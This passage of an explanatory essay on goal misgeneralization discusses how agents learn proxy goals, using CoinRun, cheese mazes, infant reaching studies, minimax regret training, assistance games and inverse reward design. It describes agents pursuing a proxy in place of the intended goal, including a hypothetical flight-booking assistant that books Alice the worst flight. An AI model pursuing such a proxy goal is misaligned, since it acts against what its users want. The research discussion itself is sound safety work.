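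The test in new layouts is the most relevant to the mug problem. Each method received 20 steps of a scripted agent's behavior, then had to predict the agent's next ten actions in a different grid. ROTE reused the programs from the first grid without further learning. Its accuracy fell, but it still reliably outperformed every other method. A rule can therefore work in a new layout without mentioning a goal, as long as it refers to the right things. "Follow the wall" still works when the wall is somewhere else. In the kitchen, "move the hand towards anything red" would still work after the swap.

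Programs can also include goals. One of the ten scripts searches for the shortest route to a green block, picks the block up and takes it to an empty corner. A program that reproduced this behavior would effectively contain a goal and a planner for reaching it.

In the grid, the cloning network had the advantage of training on 900 other runs by the same ten agents, but the handicap of working from images, while ROTE received the coordinates of every block and wall. ROTE still outperformed cloning in the simulated home, where the comparison was fairer because the researchers had trained the cloned policy, a language model, on the same kind of text descriptions that ROTE received.

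### Goal inference or supplied knowledge?

In each of these comparisons, the more successful method had more than one advantage.

| Comparison | What both sides had | What only the more successful side had |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model and 2021 networks | The same test episodes | Goal inference, object positions, the rules of the grid, a planner and a list of goals |
| Rational Inverse Reasoning with and without scores | Vision-language model, scene descriptions, planner for acting | The planner's feedback on candidate programs |
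| ROTE and cloning in the grid | Behaviour from the same ten scripts | Object coordinates and a language model that writes programs |
| ROTE and cloning in the simulated home | Scene descriptions and a pretrained language model | Explicit programs, weighted by how well they fit |

The second row is the best evidence that inference itself helps, since both methods used the same objects and planner. The last two rows suggest that describing behaviour in terms of objects and walls can help even when the method doesn't infer goals in a separate step. In Villin and colleagues' simulations, where every learner received the same description of each situation, imitation also sometimes came close to reward inference.

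An ablation, which removes or replaces one part of a system at a time, could settle the question for the Baby Intuitions Benchmark. Every learner would receive the same object positions and training episodes, then take a test in which the objects have swapped places.

| Learner | What a high score would mean |
|---|---|
| Network that predicts the next move | Knowing where the objects are was enough |
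| The same network, also given the shortest route to each object | Planning was the missing part, and the network could learn to choose among routes |
| Inverse planner whose goals can be objects or places, with equal fixed priors | Small variations in position during the eight trials were enough to separate object from place |
| Inverse planner whose goals can be objects or places, with priors learned from the training episodes | Inverse planning can find out for itself what kind of thing agents want |

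If both networks failed and the last planner succeeded, goal inference would explain the difference. If the first network succeeded, the gap between 26.3 and 99.7 would mostly reflect whether the learner received an image or a list of objects. By the calculation above, the third learner should score near 50 percent, and a much higher score would mean that the eight trials are less ambiguous than they appear.

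The second network matters because a planner can find routes, a skill separate from inferring goals. The 2021 networks had learned to predict short choices between objects and long routes to a single object, but not long routes to an object chosen from several. If they were given the routes, they would only have to learn to predict the choice.

It is fine to give a robot knowledge in a test if it will also have that knowledge in use. A designer can tell a kitchen robot which things are mugs and give it a planner for reaching them. But a fixed list of goals limits what the robot can learn. A model whose only possible goals are objects would misinterpret the person with the stiff shoulder, however many demonstrations it was given.

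## Evidence and methods that separate the candidate goals

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the person at the shelf wants the red mug and that they want whichever mug is on the left. Somebody swaps the mugs, and the person takes the red one, which is now on the right. If each goal gives its own choice a probability of 0.9 and the other choice 0.1, then

new odds = old odds × P(takes red | wants red) ÷ P(takes red | wants left) = 1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9

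The one swapped morning moved the odds from even to 9 to 1. Any number of ordinary mornings would have left them even, because both goals predict the same choice on those mornings. A second swapped morning with the same choice would raise the odds to 81 to 1, while the opposite choice would return them to even.

Habit weakens this evidence only when the choice follows the habit. If habit sends half of all reaches to the left, as in the earlier example, a reach to the left is only weak evidence that the person wants the mug on the left. But someone who wants the red mug, which is on the right, still reaches for it with probability 0.45, while someone who wants the left-hand mug reaches right with probability 0.05, so the ratio for a reach to the right is still 9.

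### Infants who saw one feature vary

Three-month-olds seem to use this kind of evidence. In *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023) showed infants up to 14 videos of a person reaching for toys that changed colour when touched. Depending on the experiment, the person reached for the same toy in different places or for different toys in the same place. They then measured how long infants looked when the hand went to a new toy in a familiar place or to a familiar toy in a new place.

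| What the infants saw first | New toy, familiar place | Familiar toy, new place | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches for one toy in one place | 22.0 seconds | 22.0 seconds | No (p = 0.875) |
| Reaches for one toy in two places | 13.2 seconds | 9.5 seconds | Yes (p = 0.007) |
| Reaches for two toys in one place | 7.3 seconds | 13.2 seconds | Yes (p = 0.003) |
| The same, but the person sat elsewhere in the test | 9.3 seconds | 15.0 seconds | Yes (p = 0.036) |
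| Back of a hand falling on one toy in two places | 11.4 seconds | 11.6 seconds | No (p = 0.870) |

The infants in the first row showed no detectable default expectation about where the hand would go. Those in the second row apparently expected it to follow the toy, and those in the third expected it to return to the same place, even though a toy the person had never touched was now there. In the fourth experiment the hand took a new path in both test events, so the infants had not just learned a movement.

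In principle, a few reaches are enough to separate the two goals. If the toy is in a second place on three of six trials, and each goal again gives its own choice a probability of 0.9, reaches for the toy on those three trials favour "that toy" over "the first place" by 9³, or 729 to 1.

The last row makes it less likely that infants only noticed which toy or place the hand touched. But the person in that experiment also looked away, let the arm drop and touched the toy with the back of the hand, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

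The comparison with the first row is less secure because Woo and colleagues ran that experiment in a laboratory with 20 infants before the pandemic, but ran the others over video calls with 24 infants each and a different actor, setting and toys. They did not repeat the ambiguous demonstrations over video. The difference between the first two experiments was also barely significant (p = 0.049). The contrast between the second and third rows is more secure because those experiments used similar methods and gave opposite results.

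### Coins in unusual places

Langosco and colleagues did something similar in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, where agents had run past a moved coin. They trained a series of agents, with the coin placed randomly in 0 to 20 percent of each agent's training levels, and counted how often each agent missed a randomly placed coin and ran to the end of the level.

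Failures became rarer as the share of training levels with randomly placed coins rose, with a large improvement at 2 percent, or about 2,000 of the 100,000 levels. A reader commenting on an earlier account of the experiment, jbkjr and Langosco's *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021), estimated that this 2 percent share cut the failure rate to about a third of its original level. If so, raising the share from 2 to 20 percent could remove at most the remaining third. The same reader noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share rose. Perhaps they had learned that running right was not enough but were not yet good at anything more complicated, though nobody tested this.

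Agents can learn to go for the coin in new positions without seeing it everywhere in training. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment for *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level also went for coins in the rest of it.

Separating the candidate goals was harder in a maze where agents were trained to reach cheese. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner, and the agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. This is probably because an agent heading for the corner still ends up close to cheese placed near it, so training on each such maze does little to change its behavior.

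Both the infants and the agents did better once the object and the place no longer coincided, so the parallel between them holds for what the evidence can rule out. Their starting points differed, since the infants had no detectable preference after ambiguous demonstrations, whereas the agents ran to the end of the level. The infants needed no more than 14 reaches, many of them informative, while the agents trained for 200 million steps. The infants also learned a place as readily as an object, which nobody tested in the agents.

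Brown and Young's agents kept some of their preference for an earlier goal after training on a new one, so situations that separate the candidate goals may not fully undo a proxy goal if a designer adds them late in training.

### Training for the largest regret

A designer who suspects a particular proxy goal can add levels that expose it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* examines what to do when nobody knows the proxy goal and the levels that expose it are rare.

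Suppose a robot trains on 1,000 mornings and scores 1 for bringing the red mug and 0 otherwise. The red mug is on the left on all but one of those mornings, so "reach left" has an average score of 0.999. In practice, training rarely finds a perfect policy, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best average, it may stop at "reach left". The paper proves more generally that if the share of situations that separate the two goals is no larger than the margin of error, a policy pursuing the proxy can pass as nearly optimal and then fail when those situations become common.

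The alternative is to judge a policy by its *regret*, how far it falls short of the best possible score in a given situation:

regret = best score any policy could get there − score this policy gets there

| Morning | Best possible score | Score for "reach left" | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mugs swapped | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cupboard locked, no mug available | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Minimax regret training searches for the policy with the smallest maximum regret. The maximum is 1 for "reach left" and 0 for "take the red mug", so a policy whose maximum regret is within 0.01 of the best must do almost perfectly on the swapped morning, however rare it is. The locked cupboard shows why the method uses regret instead of the lowest score. Every policy scores 0 that morning, so training only to raise the lowest score would not favor policies that do better after the swap.

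The theorem guarantees that any policy within a small margin of the minimax optimum is within the same margin of the best score on the true goal, whatever mixture of the available situations it later meets. This depends on two demanding assumptions, that training can produce the situations that separate the goals and that the reward is correct in them. If the simulator never swaps the mugs, regret cannot reveal the proxy, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that a capable agent may still learn the wrong goal. If the designer wrote a reward for bringing the left-hand mug, the method will produce a robot that reliably does so.

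In practice, a second program, the adversary, looks for levels where the agent's regret is high so that the agent trains on them more often. In three grid worlds, the researchers compared two such programs with ordinary training on randomly drawn levels. One program samples levels and replays those with high regret. The other, called ACCEL, also edits those levels to make similar ones.

| Grid world | Intended goal | Proxy | Separating levels needed by ordinary training |
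|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

These figures show that the 2 percent share that helped so much in CoinRun does not apply generally. In the first world, all the regret-based methods learned the intended goal when 1 percent of levels separated it from the proxy, and some learned it with fewer. Given the exact best score for each level, ACCEL did well in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000.

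Designers usually don't know the best possible score, so a practical version has to estimate it from the agent's highest score in that level so far. This failed in the third world. The levels that separate the goals there contained few chests, so the agent seldom opened many by luck. The estimated best score therefore stayed low, which made the agent's regret look small. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

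Most of the other methods also failed once levels that separate the goals became too rare, because the adversary can't replay a level that has never come up. The researchers had deliberately prevented ACCEL's edits from creating such levels. When they allowed those edits, ACCEL could avoid the proxy even if none of the original levels separated the goals.

### Keeping several goals in play

When a robot can't set up a situation that would reveal which goal is correct, it can assign probabilities to several candidates and take that uncertainty into account when it acts. This works only if the true goal is among the candidates, because Bayes' rule gives only their probabilities relative to each other, which don't show whether all of them are wrong.

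Suppose a robot considers only the goals "the red mug" and "the blue mug", but the person wants whichever mug is clean. On each of ten mornings exactly one mug is clean, and on eight of them it is the red one. With the same probabilities as before, the odds in favour of "the red mug" become 9⁸ ÷ 9², or 531,441 to 1. The two blue choices are weak evidence against that goal, since someone who wanted the red mug would slip at least twice in ten mornings about 26 percent of the time. After 100 mornings with 20 blue choices, the evidence would be much stronger, because the probability of at least 20 slips is only about 0.002. To notice this, the robot has to check how well its best candidate fits the choices, as well as which candidate fits best.

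#### Assistance games

The coffee example is an *assistance game*, in which the robot works for a reward that only the person knows at first. Earlier experiments with these games used about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

In this game, a person builds a house and an assistant helps without seeing the house's design. Each correct placement or removal of a block scores 1 and each incorrect one scores −1. Standard reinforcement learning produced an assistant that did almost nothing, probably because its early guesses about the house were usually wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero instead trains a network to predict which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, then uses these predictions to plan the assistant's actions.

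The researchers compared it with two assistants trained by imitation. The table shows the results with a simulated person over 1,000 houses not used in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitates builders | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates builders, then human assistants | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
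| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when working alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the second imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. When a participant broke a wrongly placed block, the assistant often removed similar ones.

This is strong evidence that the full training method works, but it does not show how much goal inference contributed. AssistanceZero practised with rewards calculated from the true plan, whereas the second imitator learned to assist from about nine recorded sessions with a human assistant. In a separate test, AssistanceZero did just as well using only its trained policy, without searching ahead, so a policy can retain the benefits of planning done in training. Imitation also contributed, since the best assistants were trained with a simulated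 person that combined copied human behaviour with planning.

The new houses were still arrangements of the same ten block types, so the candidate goals included all of them. A participant might want to build the roof without help, but the reward for a correct block is the same whoever places it, so no candidate goal can represent this wish. If the participant removes the assistant's roof blocks in protest, the assistant will tend to infer that they want a different roof.

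*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient algorithms for a game that the same two players play repeatedly. Over many rounds, the players' average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of what the best joint strategy would have earned. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable.

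#### Actions chosen as signals

People can make their goals clearer by choosing actions with the robot's interpretation in mind. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how much difference this can make, using an example with two block shapes. From the current position, one shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The person places one block and the robot places the last.

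Suppose the robot gives the first shape a probability of 0.2. A person who wants that shape has to place a block at the side, while someone who wants the other shape may do so half the time. After seeing a side block, an ordinary inverse planner calculates

P(first shape | side) = (0.2 × 1) ÷ (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33

It therefore puts the last block on top and builds the wrong shape. Placing a block on top would not help the person either. Whenever the robot starts below one third, no move by the person will produce the first shape, even if the robot assumes the person never makes mistakes.

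A person signalling that they want the second shape would start with the top block, because only that shape has one and the order of the blocks doesn't affect the result. A robot that expects this can infer with certainty that a person who starts with a side block wants the first shape. The method works in a single step if every goal has its own signalling action and taking that action doesn't make the goal harder to reach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac checked the method in this example by calculation, not with people.

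The responsive robot expects signals, so it can do worse than the ordinary planner when people don't signal. If they pick at random between equally good moves, two thirds of side blocks will come from people who want the second shape, and the responsive robot will misread all of them. The ordinary planner would misread only the other third. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the responsive robot still gives people more control, since someone who understands it can always get the shape they want.

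They leave out actions that are very unlikely under every candidate, such as placing a block far away, and note that a robot would typically lose confidence and not act. Not acting is sensible when the goal is unknown, but it depends on the goal producing strange actions. The person who wants a clean mug only ever takes a red mug or a blue one, and neither choice looks strange.

#### Doubting the written reward

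A designer's reward function can also be wrong in situations the designer never considered. Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants:

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward, training situations) × P(true reward)

The middle term is high for any true reward on which a robot optimizing the written reward would have scored well in training. If the designer wrote "1 for the mug on the left" with ordinary mornings in mind, "the red mug" remains a good candidate for the true reward. After the swap, the robot can look for a plan that is acceptable under both rewards. In the original paper's example, the designer forgets to mention lava because there was none in training, but the robot avoids lava because some of the rewards it considers penalize lava heavily.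 This caution would not protect the robot if no candidate reward distinguished lava from ordinary ground.

#### Asking the person

A question can present an informative choice without anyone having to set it up physically. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes an assistant that learns to book Alice's flights from two of her past choices. Both times she chose a non-stop night flight over alternatives that all had a stop and were mostly cheaper. Her strong dislike of stops explains both choices, so they don't show how she feels about high prices or night flights. The assistant happens to learn that she likes high prices and night flights, and it books the worst flight available.

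To reveal the error, the assistant could ask Alice to choose between two non-stop daytime flights at different prices, then between a day flight and a night flight at the same price. The first answer would show whether price matters to her, and the second whether time of day does. More choices between flights with and without stops would not reveal the error.

A robot should ask when

probability of a mistake × cost of a mistake > cost of asking

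If bringing the wrong mug is ten times as bad as asking a question, the robot should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 10 percent. At even odds it should ask. After one informative morning the chance is exactly 10 percent, so asking and not asking are equally good. This rule fails when the true goal is not among the candidates. The robot with odds of 531,441 to 1 in favour of the red mug would calculate almost no chance of a mistake, so it would not ask. Even if it asked "red or blue?", it would learn the correct answer for today but not the reason for it. Asking "Which mug would you like, and why?" gives the person a chance to mention the washing-up.

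An agent can also ask for help because a situation is unfamiliar. According to the minimax regret paper, Trinh and colleagues (2024) studied agents that detect unfamiliar situations and accept a penalty to consult an expert. New situations can also be useful before anyone labels them. *CoinRun* reports that an agent generalized correctly when it continued to learn in levels with a moved coin, without any information about rewards. Such levels show that the coin and the end wall can be in different places, but they can't by themselves show which one the designer cares about.

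#### Combining words with actions

People often give an instruction that is ambiguous on its own while doing something that makes it clear. In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues combined the two in *cooperative language-guided inverse planning*. Their system treats the person as a partner who has a joint plan in mind, and uses a language model to estimate how likely the person would be to give an instruction under each possible plan. Put simply, if words and actions are independent once the goal is known,

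P(goal | words, actions) ∝ P(words | goal) × P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose someone making coffee says "pass me the red one" to a robot that initially assigns equal probability to the person wanting a red mug, a red bowl, a blue mug or a blue bowl. Suppose also that the person would say those words with probability 0.4 if they wanted something red and 0.02 otherwise, and would be making coffee with probability 0.8 if they wanted a mug and 0.1 if they wanted a bowl.

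| Evidence used | Red mug | Red bowl | Blue mug | Blue bowl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Actions only | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

If the person wants the red oven glove, which is not one of the robot's four candidate goals, the robot will still be 85 percent sure of the red mug. By speaking, the person can name a goal outside those four, which they cannot do by reaching. "The oven glove" would be improbable under all four candidates. A system that could add goals from the words it hears could then consider the glove, but one that can only rescale the probabilities of its existing goals would still pick one of the four.
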